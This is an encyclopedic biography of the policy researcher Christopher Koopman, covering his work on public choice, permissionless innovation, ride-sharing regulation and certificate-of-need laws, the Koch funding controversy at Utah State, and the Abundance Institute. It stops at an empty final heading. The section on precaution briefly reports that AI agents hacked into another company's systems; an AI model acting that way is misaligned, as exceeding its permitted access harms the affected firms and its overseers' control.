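# Christopher Koopman: career and policy work from the Mercatus Center to the Abundance Institute

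## Education, first posts and the ideas he worked with

Christopher Koopman is an American lawyer and policy researcher. He is chief executive of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit in Salt Lake City that argues for fewer legal barriers to new technologies, chiefly AI and energy. He spent the earlier part of his career at two university research centres: the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented centre at George Mason University in Virginia, and the Center for Growth and Opportunity (CGO) at Utah State University. His main posts, in order:

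- by the end of 2014: research fellow at Mercatus and programme manager of its Project for the Study of American Capitalism
- between 2016 and early 2018: promotion to senior research fellow and director of the Technology Policy Program at Mercatus
- 2018: senior director of strategy and research at the CGO, and later its executive director
- 2021: a four-year appointment to Utah's Personal Privacy Oversight Commission, alongside his main job
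- 2024: chief executive of the Abundance Institute

### Law school, teaching and Mercatus

Koopman has a J.D., the standard American law degree, from Ave Maria University. He also has an LL.M., a postgraduate law degree, in law and economics from George Mason. That field uses economic reasoning to study how legal rules change what people do. While he was a research fellow at Mercatus, he taught in George Mason's economics department and law school, according to his biography at FEE, a free-market educational foundation. He also taught a course called Economics of Regulation for TFAS, which runs programmes for students in Washington.

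Koopman told Congress in May 2018 that much of his work over the previous five years had dealt with the effect of regulation on innovation, which suggests he began around 2013. In December 2014, when his first paper on the sharing economy (markets such as Uber and Airbnb) was new, the Daily Beast introduced him as a research fellow and programme manager. He was still a research fellow after Forbes put him on its "30 Under 30" list for law and policy in 2016, so he was promoted to director after that. He had left for Utah by 22 May 2018, when the record of the Joint Economic Committee hearing *Breaking Through the Regulatory Barrier* (2018) lists him under his CGO title. He remained a senior affiliated scholar at the Mercatus Center, which now lists him as a former one.

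Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, appointed Koopman to the privacy commission, according to the Center for Growth and Opportunity. A TEDAI conference biography describes him as the commission's chairman.

### Public choice

The committee's chairman introduced Koopman in 2018 as a researcher with a particular focus on "public choice and the economics of government favoritism", a phrase that also appears in his Cato Unbound biography from the Mercatus years. Public choice is the branch of economics that studies officials, voters and lobbies as people who respond to their own incentives, much as buyers and sellers do. Its best-known result concerns small and large groups.

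Suppose a town of 100,000 people has 50 taxi owners, and the council caps the number of taxis at 50. Fares go up, and the cap costs each resident $10 a year, or $1 million in all. The owners gain $800,000, or $16,000 each. The town as a whole loses the other $200,000, which is the value of rides that people would have taken at the lower fare. If everyone voted on the cap with full knowledge, it would lose by 99,950 votes to 50.

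Suppose that attending an evening council meeting costs a person $40 in time and trouble. Every owner has reason to go, because $16,000 is at stake, but a resident can win back at most $10. That hardly makes it worthwhile for a resident even to find out that the cap exists. If each owner contributes $800, a twentieth of the yearly gain, the owners have $40,000 to hire a lobbyist. The residents could match that with 40 cents each, but somebody would have to collect the money, and residents who refused to pay would still get the lower fares. A council member who votes to lift the cap can therefore expect determined opposition from the 50 owners and little support from residents.

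The same incentives act on the agency that runs the taxi system. Its staff hear from the owners every week and almost never from passengers, and over the years they may come to treat the owners' interests as their own. Economists call this regulatory capture, the tendency of an agency to serve the established firms it regulates.

Much of Koopman's output at Mercatus fits this pattern, including papers and testimony on taxi rules, craft brewing laws, occupational licensing and certificate-of-need laws. Certificate-of-need laws require a hospital or clinic to get a state's approval before it opens or expands. Mercatus files much of this work under "Corporate Welfare". In each case the suspicion is that rules lawmakers defend as protecting the public mainly protect existing firms.

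The theory predicts who will lobby and who will probably win, but it cannot show whether a given rule is bad, and that limit matters for everything Koopman built on it. The taxi example simply assumed that the cap did no good. If the cap prevented accidents worth $15 a year to each resident, the town would do well to keep it, and the same 50 owners would still lobby for it out of self-interest. The theory can also give reason to doubt deregulation. Fifty firms that would each save $16,000 from the repeal of a safety rule have the same advantage over a public that would lose a few dollars a head. Public choice therefore gives reason to expect too little protection in some places and too much in others, and only evidence about a particular rule can show which is the case.

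### Permissionless innovation

Public choice explains why bad rules might survive. The second idea behind Koopman's work is permissionless innovation, the policy view that new technologies should be allowed by default and restricted only when a serious harm is shown. In *Technology and Innovation*, an overview of its research in the field, the Mercatus Center contrasts this view with a "precautionary approach", which it blames for complicated permit requirements and red tape.

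Adam Thierer is the writer most closely tied to the idea, and Koopman cited Thierer's book *Permissionless Innovation* (revised edition, 2016) to Congress. Thierer worked at the Cato Institute, the Heritage Foundation and the Adam Smith Institute and was president of the Progress and Freedom Foundation before spending twelve years as a senior fellow at Mercatus. He is now a resident senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington.

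Thierer is Koopman's co-author and intellectual ally but does not work for him. An earlier version of the Abundance Institute's website listed eleven staff and twelve fellows, and Thierer was not among them. In September 2026 he was still writing for his employer, the R Street Institute, as a co-author of *Abundance Democrats Have a Data Center Problem* (2026). He does write with people at the Abundance Institute, including Neil Chilson, its head of AI policy. In testimony to a House committee, Chilson (2026) cited an article that he and Thierer had published that June.

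Thierer puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to stop a new product. They should have to make a compelling case that it will do serious harm, and until then people should be free to try it. His reason is that nobody, regulators included, can foresee how people will use an invention or adapt to it, and they find out by trial and error. A policy built around the worst imaginable outcome stops the trials and so rules out the best outcomes, which nobody could have predicted either. When something goes wrong, courts, consumer-protection agencies and competitors can deal with it afterwards.

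Thierer also predicts what he calls "innovation arbitrage", in which innovators will "move to those jurisdictions that provide a legal and regulatory environment more hospitable" to them, as capital already does. A country with strict rules would then lose the industry without preventing the technology.

Koopman made this case to Congress in testimony published by the Center for Growth and Opportunity as *Koopman Testifies Before Joint Economic Committee* (2018). His main evidence was the internet. In the 1990s, he noted, both parties agreed on a law that made it national policy to keep the internet's market "unfettered by Federal or State regulation", and for thirty years the country dealt with harms after they happened. Entrepreneurs could offer new services without first asking a regulator. Koopman cited Vint Cerf, one of the internet's designers, who credits that freedom for the economic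 gains that followed.

The internet is a strong example, but only one. Besides being lightly regulated, it grew out of a government research network, Arpanet, and spread while computers were getting cheaper every year. Its success therefore cannot show how much of the growth came from the absence of permits.

Koopman's example of arbitrage was flight sharing. Private pilots in America had long used cork boards at airports to find passengers who would share a flight. In 2013 a company named Flytenow made an app for this, and within two years 25,000 pilots and passengers were using it. The Federal Aviation Administration then relied on guidance some thirty years old to declare the pilots "common carriers", the legal class of those who offer transport to the public. This made it illegal for them to fly without commercial certification. Meanwhile, Wingly, a similar company in Europe, reached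 150,000 users and 10,000 pilots.

That is good evidence that an old rule can shut down a new service for reasons that have little to do with the service. It is weaker evidence for arbitrage, because Flytenow did not move to Europe; Wingly, a different firm, grew up there. Wingly was also regulated. By Koopman's own account, the European Aviation Safety Agency extended its existing rules to cover the platforms and worked with Wingly on safety. The comparison supports flexible regulation over rigid regulation, but it doesn't show what would happen with no prior approval at all.

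Others at the 2018 hearing disagreed about how much regulation matters. Senator Martin Heinrich, the committee's senior Democrat, argued that a lack of capital holds small firms back far more than regulation does. He pointed out that loans of under $100,000 had fallen from 33 percent of bank lending in 2008 to 22 percent in 2016. Joseph Kennedy, an economist at the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, took a position between the two. ITIF's *Testimony to the Joint Economics Committee on Regulatory Red Tape* (2018) argues that regulation is most justified where it corrects a market failure, and that it does least damage when it sets clear long-term goals and lets firms decide how to meet them.

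Koopman conceded to the committee that in many fields "serious and legitimate concerns" make it tempting to require approval in advance, and that such approval can address many of them. He objected that it also reduces innovation and growth. He did not estimate how much would be lost or offer a test for when the loss might be justified, and defenders of precaution have most to say on these points.

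### The case for precaution

The precautionary approach is the view that a new technology should be held back until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. Its defenders point out that dealing with harm afterwards works when the victims can sue, the firm can pay and money or repairs can undo the damage, but fails when the harm is permanent, as when people die or a pathogen begins to spread.

Drug approval is the classic example. Thalidomide, a sedative that went on sale in West Germany in 1957, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, kept it off the American market by refusing to approve it without better evidence of safety. Many of the families in other countries later received compensation, but it could not undo the injuries.

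A second invented example shows why waiting can make sense even when disaster is unlikely. Suppose a technology has a 1 in 100 chance of doing $2 trillion of damage, and a year of review would cost $4 billion in delayed benefits but have an even chance of catching any fault in time. On average, the review prevents $10 billion of damage (0.01 × 0.5 × $2 trillion), well over its cost. But in more than 99 cases out of 100 it would find nothing and look like unnecessary bureaucracy.

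Opponents of precaution often cite past false alarms. The University of Utah's *Abundance Institute brings optimistic view to U partnership* recalls old fears that now seem ridiculous, such as the belief that cycling caused appendicitis or that radio softened the brain. Such a list shows that people scare easily, but not that precaution isn't worthwhile, because a sensible precautionary policy would also produce many false alarms and the list leaves out the warnings that proved right.

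If the chance of disaster is instead 1 in 1,000, the same review saves only $1 billion and is not worth the delay. Nobody knows the correct figure for a new technology, and almost any delay can look justified if the imagined disaster is large enough. Thierer makes this complaint about worst-case thinking, and it is fair. But his own rule also has a weakness, because it allows restrictions only after someone has shown a serious harm, and with some technologies there may be no convincing proof until that harm occurs.

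AI is the current test of this disagreement, partly because some of the people who warn of irreversible harm are making the product. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?* (2026), Paul Barrett describes how Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic stress that their technology poses an existential threat. Barrett regards these warnings as misdirection, but his distrust of the executives' motives does not settle whether the danger is real. He also reports that OpenAI's AI agents hacked into another company's systems in July 2026, and that Anthropic disclosed that criminals and state-sponsored groups had used its models to design bombs and deadly pathogens. A company can usually recover from a hack, but a remedy would come too late once a pathogen had been released.

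### Federal preemption

Whether AI companies need permission in America depends partly on which government makes the rules. Federal law can displace state law, which is called federal preemption, because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme where the two conflict. Congress can preempt the states by replacing their rules with its own, or by forbidding them to regulate a subject without setting a federal rule. Preemption can therefore increase regulation or reduce it. A strict federal rule could require more of companies than before, while a bare ban on state rules would bring back something close to the permissionless default.

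In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) urged Congress to act promptly on AI. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Federal Preemption of Certain AI State Laws and Regulations* (2026) asked for temporary preemption of certain state AI laws while Congress works out a national framework. Demand Progress' *130+ Groups Ask Congress to Reject AI Preemption Bill* (2026) objected that one such bill would in effect eliminate the states' own safeguards.

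Koopman had dealt with the same question at the state and local level while he was at Mercatus, where he worked on a policy brief that called for states to preempt local regulation of home sharing. But when he joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity, he praised policymakers in cities and states for "taking the lead in identifying the policies that the entire country needs".

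## Research at Mercatus on rules for new kinds of business

Regulators had written rules for hotels and taxis, but by 2014 Airbnb and Uber were selling much the same services without following many of them. Koopman addressed this problem that December in a paper with Thierer and Matthew Mitchell. Mitchell, an economist with a doctorate from George Mason, directed the Mercatus project on American capitalism that Koopman managed. Mitchell has since joined the Fraser Institute, a Canadian free-market think tank.

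In *The Sharing Economy and Consumer Protection Regulation* (2014), Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer argue that online markets now protect customers better than many of the old rules do, and that governments should therefore relax those rules instead of extending them to newcomers. A law journal at Pepperdine University published the paper in 2015.

### The 2014 paper

The authors define the sharing economy as any marketplace that connects scattered individuals "to share or exchange otherwise underutilized assets", whether or not money changes hands. A spare bedroom is one such asset, and so is a car that stands parked most of the day. In their account, these markets create value in five ways:

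- They put idle property to use.
- They bring in more buyers and sellers, which strengthens competition and lets people specialise.
- They make it cheaper to find a trading partner, agree on terms and check that the other side delivers.
- They collect reviews from past customers, which reduces asymmetric information, the situation in which one side of a deal (usually the seller) knows more about quality than the other.
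- They let suppliers get around regulators whom the existing firms have captured.

Few economists would dispute the gains from using idle property, increasing competition and lowering transaction costs. The case for deregulation depends on the claims about reviews and regulatory capture.

Governments usually defend economic regulation as consumer protection, citing costs that fall on third parties, too little competition, price gouging, asymmetric information and unequal bargaining power. Koopman and colleagues argue that good intentions are not evidence of good results, and that agencies are prone to regulatory capture.

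They give several reasons for this. One is that small groups organise more easily, as with the 50 taxi owners. Another is that firms know their own costs and technology far better than officials do, so an agency deciding whether a fare is too high must get much of its information from the companies, which gives them influence over the decision.

People who know taxi regulation well also move back and forth between the agency and the companies, through what is called the revolving door, because their skill is worth little anywhere else and the companies value their contacts. Finally, firms can make officials' work unpleasant by complaining in public, which economists call "squawking", and officials may give way to keep them quiet. The authors quote Washington's taxi regulator as saying that it "does not fight with the people it regulates".

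They argue that regulatory capture leaves customers with fewer choices. New York had 21,000 licensed taxis in 1931 but 12,799 in 2006, when it had about a million more people. Rules also tend to multiply. If a city fixes fares, taxi firms compete on quality instead, which gives them a reason to ask for limits on quality too. Some cities require all taxis to be the same colour, which makes it hard for passengers on the street to pick out the better company.

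The New York figures show that the number of taxis fell, but not why, or how many taxis would have suited the city. A later submission to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, gives a better example of protection. In that submission, *The Sharing Economy*, Koopman, Mitchell and Thierer (2015) describe a proposal before Washington's city council to make ride-sharing firms charge at least five times the taxi fare. The proposal's drafters openly stated that the new service should not "directly compete with or undercut taxicab service".

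In the 2014 paper, the authors rely on private insurance, contracts and lawsuits to deal with cases where something goes wrong. They accept that it is a real problem if taxis must obey rules that don't apply to Uber. They would solve it by "deregulating down", which means freeing taxis from those rules, and would leave new firms with only minimal requirements, which they don't specify.

They also cite a poll in which 93 percent of economists agreed that consumers gain when Uber and Lyft can compete with taxis. But the economists were asked to assume that both sides would face equal "genuine safety and insurance requirements". They endorsed ending controls on fares and routes, a narrower reform than the one the paper proposes.

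### Used cars and ratings

In 1970, the economist George Akerlof showed how asymmetric information can ruin a market, using the example of used cars. Suppose 100 dealers each offer one car. Fifty are good, worth $10,000 to a buyer and $8,000 to the dealer. The other fifty are bad, worth $4,000 to a buyer and $3,000 to the dealer. Every car could sell at a price that leaves both sides better off.

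But if buyers can't tell the cars apart, they will pay no more than the average value, $7,000. Dealers with good cars won't sell at that price. Buyers realise that only bad cars are left, so the price drops to $4,000 or less. Because none of the good cars sell, dealers and buyers together miss out on gains of $100,000 (50 × $2,000).

Now suppose that all the dealers have sold cars before and that their customers rated them. Of the 50 dealers with good cars, 45 have a high rating, but so do 10 of the 50 with bad ones. A car from a highly rated dealer is worth, on average, (45 × $10,000 + 10 × $4,000) ÷ 55, or about $8,900. That is more than the $8,000 a dealer needs, so 45 good cars sell and the market recovers $90,000 of the lost $100,000 without any inspections. Koopman and his co-authors mean this mechanism when they write that the internet "largely solves" the problem.

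Ratings stop working if they are too generous. If disappointed customers keep quiet and 40 of the dealers with bad cars also earn a high rating, the average value falls to about $7,200 and the good cars leave the market again. At these prices, good cars stay on the market only if they make up at least two thirds of the highly rated cars.

The FTC held a workshop on the sharing economy in June 2015. Its staff report, *The “Sharing” Economy* (2016), describes what the invited experts knew about real ratings. The experts broadly agreed that ratings worked well enough for these markets to grow. In one experiment, an established eBay dealer sold matching goods under his usual name and under new ones, and buyers were willing to pay about 8 percent more when he used his usual name, which they could check.

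The experts also described rating inflation of a kind that would wreck the used-car market. An early study of eBay found that 99.1 percent of buyers' comments were positive, partly because unhappy buyers tended to leave without commenting. When both sides rate each other, people may fear that a bad review will bring one in return. Airbnb responded in 2014 by holding back each review until the other side had written one. New sellers have no record, and a seller who is about to quit can use a good record to cheat customers. Much of the evidence came from eBay, where people sell goods, and the FTC staff called for more research on services.

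Even an honest rating covers only what the customer notices. Suppose a driver has no insurance for paid rides, and one ride in 500,000 ends in a crash that leaves the passenger with $300,000 in medical bills. That is an average loss of 60 cents a ride. A driver who gives 2,000 rides a year has a 1 in 250 chance of such a crash each year, so nearly all uninsured drivers will have ratings as good as those of insured ones, and they can charge less. A bad review after the crash won't cover the passenger's medical bills, and a lawsuit won't help much if the driver has no money.

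Ratings also reflect only the views of the buyer and the seller. A driver and a passenger may give each other five stars for a trip that added to a traffic jam, and a guest may praise a flat where a party kept the neighbours awake.

### The Cato Unbound debate

Several of these harms came up in 2015, when Cato Unbound, the online journal of a libertarian think tank, the Cato Institute, invited four writers to debate the subject. In *Level the Playing Field*, Matthew Feeney of Cato opened with a case for deregulation. The economist Dean Baker, the journalist Avi Asher-Schapiro and Koopman replied.

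Koopman agreed with Feeney but focused on a compromise that was then spreading among the states. Colorado and California had legalised services like Uber under a new category, "transportation network companies", with its own requirements, and Virginia was about to follow. Under Virginia's pending law, a company would have to pay $100,000 for a licence and $60,000 a year after that. Uber could easily afford this, but a small rival might not. Koopman concluded that the big platforms had good reason to welcome such laws, which would protect them from new competitors. He was applying the theory of regulatory capture to companies he had been defending.

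He also warned that the new category would soon be out of date, because lawmakers had assumed that the platform doesn't own the car and that a person drives it. Both assumptions have since proved wrong for driverless taxis, and California made their operators apply for separate permits. Koopman wanted officials to use existing laws on fraud, theft and liability before writing new ones.

Baker, a co-founder of the Center for Economic and Policy Research, accepted much of this. He wrote that taxi companies had used regulation to keep competitors out and that Uber deserved credit for breaking their hold. But he argued that many taxi rules served a purpose. A traveller taking a cab from an airport at two in the morning shouldn't have to research whether its brakes are safe. Ordinary car insurance doesn't cover commercial driving. Taxi companies usually had to keep some vehicles that disabled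 passengers could use, and they took cash from people without credit cards.

Baker wanted lawmakers to modernise these rules and apply them equally to Uber and taxis, along with rules on workers' compensation, the minimum wage and overtime pay. He suggested that if Uber's own safety checks were good, the law could require them for everybody. He also favoured fees or limits on the number of cars, since each car adds to congestion.

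Koopman and Baker therefore agreed that taxis and Uber should face the same rules, but disagreed about how many were worth keeping. Koopman's only reply did little to settle that question. He repeated the definition and the five benefits from the 2014 paper, then argued that his opponents had described the failings of particular firms. He wrote that each failing gave a rival a chance to make money by doing better, and that anecdotes were a poor basis for regulating a whole industry. He did not address insurance, disabled access or labour law individually.

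His point about rivals is good where customers notice a fault and will pay to avoid it, as with rude drivers or dirty cars. Competition doesn't help with congestion, because no passenger pays extra to reduce traffic for other people. It also doesn't help much with wheelchair access if an adapted van costs more than its passengers' fares bring in.

The warning about anecdotes was a fair criticism of Asher-Schapiro, who relied heavily on one driver whose pay had fallen from $1,200 a week to $400. But Koopman had no measurements to offer. He and his coauthors didn't estimate the effect of any rule in the 2014 paper, and they listed the comparison between ratings and regulation as a question for further research.

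### Certificate-of-need laws

Koopman measured the effects of health care regulation with Thomas Stratmann, an economist at George Mason University. New York passed the first certificate-of-need law in 1964. In 1974 Congress made some federal money depend on such laws, and nearly every state adopted one. Congress dropped the condition in 1986, and some states then repealed their laws, so researchers could compare states with and without them.

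Many states defend these laws as a way to protect rural hospitals from surgical centres, which do operations that don't need an overnight stay. Suppose a hospital earns $1 million a year from simple operations on insured patients and loses $900,000 on emergency care. If a new centre takes half of those operations, which people in the field call "cream-skimming", the hospital's $100,000 surplus becomes a $400,000 loss. The hospital may then close, leaving the county without an emergency room.

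If the laws prevent such closures, states that have them should have more rural hospitals. Stratmann and Koopman (2016), in *Entry Regulation and Rural Health Care*, tested this with data on all 50 states from 1984 to 2011. Their basic model was:

ln(hospitals per 100,000 people) = α + γ × (1 if the state has a law, 0 if not) + controls + year effects

The controls covered income, poverty, unemployment, age, race, health and population size. The estimate of γ was about −0.35. Since e^−0.35 is roughly 0.70, states with a law had 30 percent fewer hospitals per head than similar states without one. The gap was the same for rural hospitals. States that specifically regulated surgical centres had 14 percent fewer of them overall and 13 percent fewer in rural areas.

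Stratmann and Koopman said their method did not let them draw conclusions about cause and effect. The states that repealed their laws in the 1980s included Idaho, Kansas, South Dakota and Wyoming, where people live far apart and need more hospitals per head to have one within reach. The controls don't include population density, so geography could explain at least part of the gap. Without controls, the yearly differences in total hospitals weren't statistically significant, although those in rural hospitals were. The paper reasonably challenges the claim that these laws preserve rural hospitals, but it can't show that the laws reduce their number.

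Koopman and his colleagues nevertheless took the subject to lawmakers. Stratmann's *Certificate-of-Need Work* lists policy briefs for Virginia in 2015 and for Michigan and North Carolina in 2016.

The Cato Institute acknowledged in a 2024 article that most research on certificate-of-need laws had found only correlations. Six states dropped the requirement for surgical centres between 1991 and 2019, which makes it possible to compare each state before and after the change and so rule out fixed features such as geography as explanations. Stratmann, Bjoerkheim and Koopman (2025), in *The causal effect of repealing Certificate‐of‐Need laws for ambulatory surgical centers*, found that repeal raised the number of centres per head by 44 to 47 percent statewide and by 92 to 112 percent in rural areas. They found no evidence that rural hospitals closed as a result.

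The rural increase is small in absolute terms. In the 2016 data, the average was about half a centre per 100,000 rural residents, so doubling it adds roughly one centre for every 200,000. Six repeals are also a small sample, and legislators may have acted in places where the number of surgical centres was about to grow anyway. The fear of cream-skimming also has some basis. *Certificate of Need Laws, Competition, and Hospital Behavior* (Munnich and Chicoine, 2016) cites several studies that link competition from surgical centres to fewer outpatients and lower profits at hospitals.

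Even so, this is the best evidence Koopman has produced that a rule meant to help the public mainly kept competitors out. *After CON*, an article in George Mason's law review, counts 24 states that still require a certificate for surgical centres, compared with 26 in the 2016 study. Certificates of need work much like a cap on taxis, so the results support Koopman's case against caps, but they provide little evidence about rules on brake inspections or insurance.

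### Ride-hailing and home sharing since 2015

Policymakers mostly took the middle course that Koopman had criticised. The experts at the FTC workshop agreed that some taxi rules, such as driver vetting, car inspections and compulsory insurance, should also apply to Uber in some form. By late 2016 many states and cities had adopted versions of these rules written for the platforms. There was no such agreement about Airbnb, which remained in dispute with hotels over taxes, housing and whether many of its hosts were really running a business. New York City went further in 2018, limiting the number of ride-hailing cars and setting minimum pay for their drivers, much as Baker had suggested.

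In 2017, Calo, a law professor, and Rosenblat, an ethnographer who had spent about three years studying Uber's drivers, raised a different objection. *The Taking Economy* argues that the platform itself now has the advantage in information, because it monitors both sides of every deal, sets the terms and decides what each side sees. Some passengers reported that nearby cars on Uber's map vanished once they ordered a ride. Uber's own researchers found that people with a low phone battery were more willing to pay higher prices. Uber denied using battery levels to set prices or showing misleading cars to manipulate customers.

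Calo and Rosenblat admit that many of their concerns are speculative, because outsiders can't see how the software works, and most of their evidence is about one company. But their argument exposes a gap in the 2014 paper's claim that online tools, unlike regulators, "cannot be captured". A platform designs its own rating system and often earns a fee on each sale, so it may gain from flattering ratings. Drivers and hosts also find it harder to leave because they can't easily take their ratings to a competitor.

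Two cases involving Uber gave mixed support to Koopman's preference for dealing with harm after it occurs. In January 2017 the FTC settled a complaint that Uber had exaggerated drivers' earnings in its recruitment advertisements. The agency used a general law against deception and needed no special rules for platforms, which is roughly what Koopman had recommended. Two months later, the New York Times revealed that Uber had used a tool called Greyball to identify city inspectors and show them a fake version of the app so that they couldn't find drivers to fine. Officials can deal with harm afterwards only if they can see what a company does, which Uber had tried to prevent.

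The growth of these companies is good evidence that ratings help strangers trade, but weaker evidence that ratings can replace regulation. In many places Uber grew under rules on insurance and driver checks, so its success can't show how passengers would have fared without those rules.

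## From Utah State University to the Abundance Institute

When Koopman left Mercatus in 2018, he joined the Center for Growth and Opportunity at Utah State University, a public university in Logan. The research centre was about a year old. In May 2017, the Huntsman Foundation and the Charles Koch Foundation had each promised $25 million to the university's business school. Charles Koch is an industrialist who has funded libertarian research and campaigns for decades. Utah State University's *USU Huntsman School of Business Receives $50 Million Gift* (2017) presents the centre as a place to study how individuals, business and government interact. The Utah Statesman, the student newspaper, reported that most of the Huntsman money would go to a scholarship programme, while the Koch money would pay for the centre and six new professors.

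### The centre's work and money

By 2021, the CGO worked mainly on technology, immigration and the environment. The Charles Koch Foundation's *The Center for Growth and Opportunity* (2021) describes its research on broadband, on misinformation and voting, and on portable benefits, which are insurance or savings that workers keep when they change jobs. Portable benefits could give Uber drivers some of the protection Baker had wanted in the Cato debate, without making them employees. The centre also published a proposal to auction the right to hire foreign workers. It counted students as staff, and they helped to commission, edit and check research. Some were lead authors.

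The centre had its offices in the business school, and most of its staff were students or faculty, but it was legally a separate charity. Public News Service (2018) quoted a university lawyer as saying that it was "not a USU entity and its employees are not USU employees". It therefore did not have to answer public records requests, according to SourceWatch's *Center for Growth and Opportunity*, a page by a progressive watchdog group hostile to Koch's network.

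SourceWatch also collected figures from tax filings. The centre's revenue was $3.5 million in 2017, $3.9 million in 2018 and $5.5 million in 2019. About a third of the money over those three years came from Fidelity's charitable fund. Donors to that fund recommend charities for it to support, so the filings name Fidelity instead of them. Four conservative or libertarian funders, including the Charles Koch Institute, together gave about 3 percent. SourceWatch doesn't identify the source of the remaining 60 percent or so, and its list doesn't show how much of the $25 million Koch gift reached the centre through the university.

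### The dispute over Koch money

The Koch Foundation agreed to pay $2.5 million a year for ten years but kept the right to stop at any time. In June 2017, students protested by projecting "Sold: Utah State University" onto the business school's new building. Beth Shirley, a doctoral student who helped organise the protest, argued in Utah Public Radio's *Utah State University Responds To Student Protest of Koch Donation* (2017) that the foundation could end the payments if it disliked a piece of research. Researchers would therefore have a reason to please it, she argued, even if nobody gave them orders.

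The university's spokesman, Tim Vitale, replied that other donors also paid in instalments and that the university could withdraw too if it felt pressure. He also said that Frank Caliendo, an academic director appointed by the university, would approve or reject the centre's research. On paper, Caliendo's role was a real safeguard. The right to withdraw was a weaker one, because the university would lose $2.5 million a year and was only one of more than 300 institutions the foundation supported.

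Many professors were also uneasy. The Utah Statesman reported that in February 2018 the Faculty Senate voted 26 to 21 to set up a task force to monitor the gift. Some professors feared that the CGO would become "the next Mercatus Center". A few months after the vote, the CGO hired Koopman, one of Mercatus's directors.

That October, two campaign groups, UnKoch My Campus and the Center for Biological Diversity, published a report calling on the university to cut its ties with the CGO. They argued that the centre was using the university's reputation to continue a private think tank's campaign against public lands, to the benefit of Koch's companies. Berg's *Nonprofit report recommends USU cuts ties with Koch Foundation* (2018) covered their most serious charge, that the centre's board could veto the hiring of professors. Vitale called this "simply untrue". SourceWatch, which cites the same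 report, describes a veto over the centre's own staff. A charity's board would normally have that power, but a veto over professors would give outsiders control of university appointments.

Donor involvement before the CGO existed is better documented. In 2008, the Koch Foundation began paying for several professorships at Utah State under an agreement that required the university to involve the foundation in reviewing candidates. Student journalists Alison Berg and Carter Moore described this agreement in a 2019 investigation that The Utah Statesman published jointly with the Guardian. They also found that 13 of the CGO's people had come from Strata Policy, the think tank the campaigners were referring to, and that the two organisations shared a legal address. The university denied any connection between them.

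Parker Jeppesen, the CGO's communications director, told the students that the centre chose its research independently and that donors were "completely walled off from the research process". Jeppesen was addressing interference in particular studies, and the students reported no case of a donor changing or blocking one. A student researcher at the centre, commenting on Berg's earlier article, wrote that nobody had ever steered his conclusions and that he was working on a project to promote a way to pay for home solar panels.

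But a donor has little need to interfere with people who already share its views. The Koch Foundation pointed out that the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, criticised the CGO's creation in 2017 and then cited its immigration research in 2020. This citation is evidence that the research was useful outside Koch's circle, but it is weaker evidence of independence, since libertarians usually favour more immigration too. A study that went against the donors' views on regulation or energy would be a better test of independence.

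Reichman (2019), in *Students Ask, “Charles Koch Gave $25 Million to Our University”*, compared Koch's centres with the Confucius Institutes, which the Chinese government sponsored on American campuses. The American Association of University Professors had objected to those institutes because they lacked independence, regardless of what they taught. By that standard, a centre could fail because of who controls its hiring and research, even if the research were sound. Nor would failing that standard make the research unsound. The soundness of Koopman's work on certificate-of-need laws, for instance, depends on its data and methods, which other economists can check without knowing who paid for it.

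### Executive director and privacy commissioner

Koopman started at the CGO as senior director of strategy and research. He had become executive director by November 2020, when InfluenceWatch, a conservative-run guide to advocacy groups, consulted the centre's staff pages. He ranked below Blake Dursteler, the president and chief executive.

Koopman joined the CGO after it opened, and its announcement of his arrival described it as already founded. The University of Utah writes that he "helped launch" the centre, which is fair only in a loose sense. The CGO's spending rose from less than $800,000 in 2017 to $3.7 million in 2018, so he arrived while it was still building up its work.

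In June 2021, he joined Utah's new 12-member Personal Privacy Oversight Commission. Schill (2021), in *USU data law expert named to state privacy commission*, explains that the legislature created the commission that year to guide officials, particularly the police, on the use of new technology. The commission develops privacy practices that state agencies can adopt, and it can review how government uses technology. The governor, attorney general and state auditor each chose some of the members, who included a sheriff, an American Civil Liberties Union lawyer and several security specialists.

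The job was compatible with Koopman's general views. Permissionless innovation mainly concerns what private inventors may do, while the commission dealt with the state's own use of personal data. Public choice theory gives no reason to trust officials to limit themselves.

The undated TEDAI conference biography that calls him the commission's chairman also gives his title at the Abundance Institute, so it describes his position in 2024 or later. It is unclear when he became chairman. His four-year term should have ended around June 2025, unless the governor reappointed him. A biography on the CGO's website still mentioned the appointment in August 2026 but did not indicate whether he was still a member.

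### Founding the Abundance Institute

Koopman has described his move to the Abundance Institute in 2024 as a choice between observing problems and fixing them. During his years of studying technology policy, he told the University of Utah, he came to think that more could be done to recreate the conditions in which the web had grown up. "Several of us decided to roll up our sleeves," he said. An early version of the Abundance Institute's website set out four methods:

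- invest in finding and developing talent
- support a community of "optimists, founders, and innovators"
- shape policy before new technologies become mainstream
- shift public attitudes from pessimism to optimism

The emphasis on acting early makes sense in terms of public choice. By the time a technology is common, older firms have had years to lobby against it, and officials have usually decided which existing rules apply. Flytenow, the flight-sharing company, ran into a decades-old rule and had little chance to change it. But lawmakers who act early have little evidence of what harm a technology might do, so they must rely more on predictions, whether hopeful or fearful.

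At least five of the eleven people on the institute's staff list in late 2024 had worked at the CGO, and a sixth had served on its editorial board.

| Person | Position at the CGO | Position at the Abundance Institute, late 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Koopman | Executive director | Chief executive |
| Parker Jeppesen | Director of external relations | Head of public affairs |
| Eli Dourado | Senior research fellow | Chief economist |
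| Neil Chilson | Senior research fellow | Head of AI policy |
| Josh Smith | Research manager | Energy policy lead |
| Richard Evans | Editorial board member | Senior economist |

Jeppesen had also worked at Strata Policy, and IEEE PES's *Josh T. Smith* lists Smith as a former Strata analyst. The institute's outside fellows included Lynne Kiesling, an economist who had written for the CGO on energy markets, and Louis Anslow of the Pessimists Archive, which collects past scares about new inventions.

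The University of Utah and Deseret News, a Salt Lake City newspaper, both call Koopman the institute's founder. His phrase "several of us" suggests that others helped to start it, most likely some of his colleagues from the CGO. But neither source names a co-founder, and colleagues who joined early did not necessarily help to found it. It is safest to say that Koopman founded the institute with help from others, whom he has not named.

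### Legal form and funding

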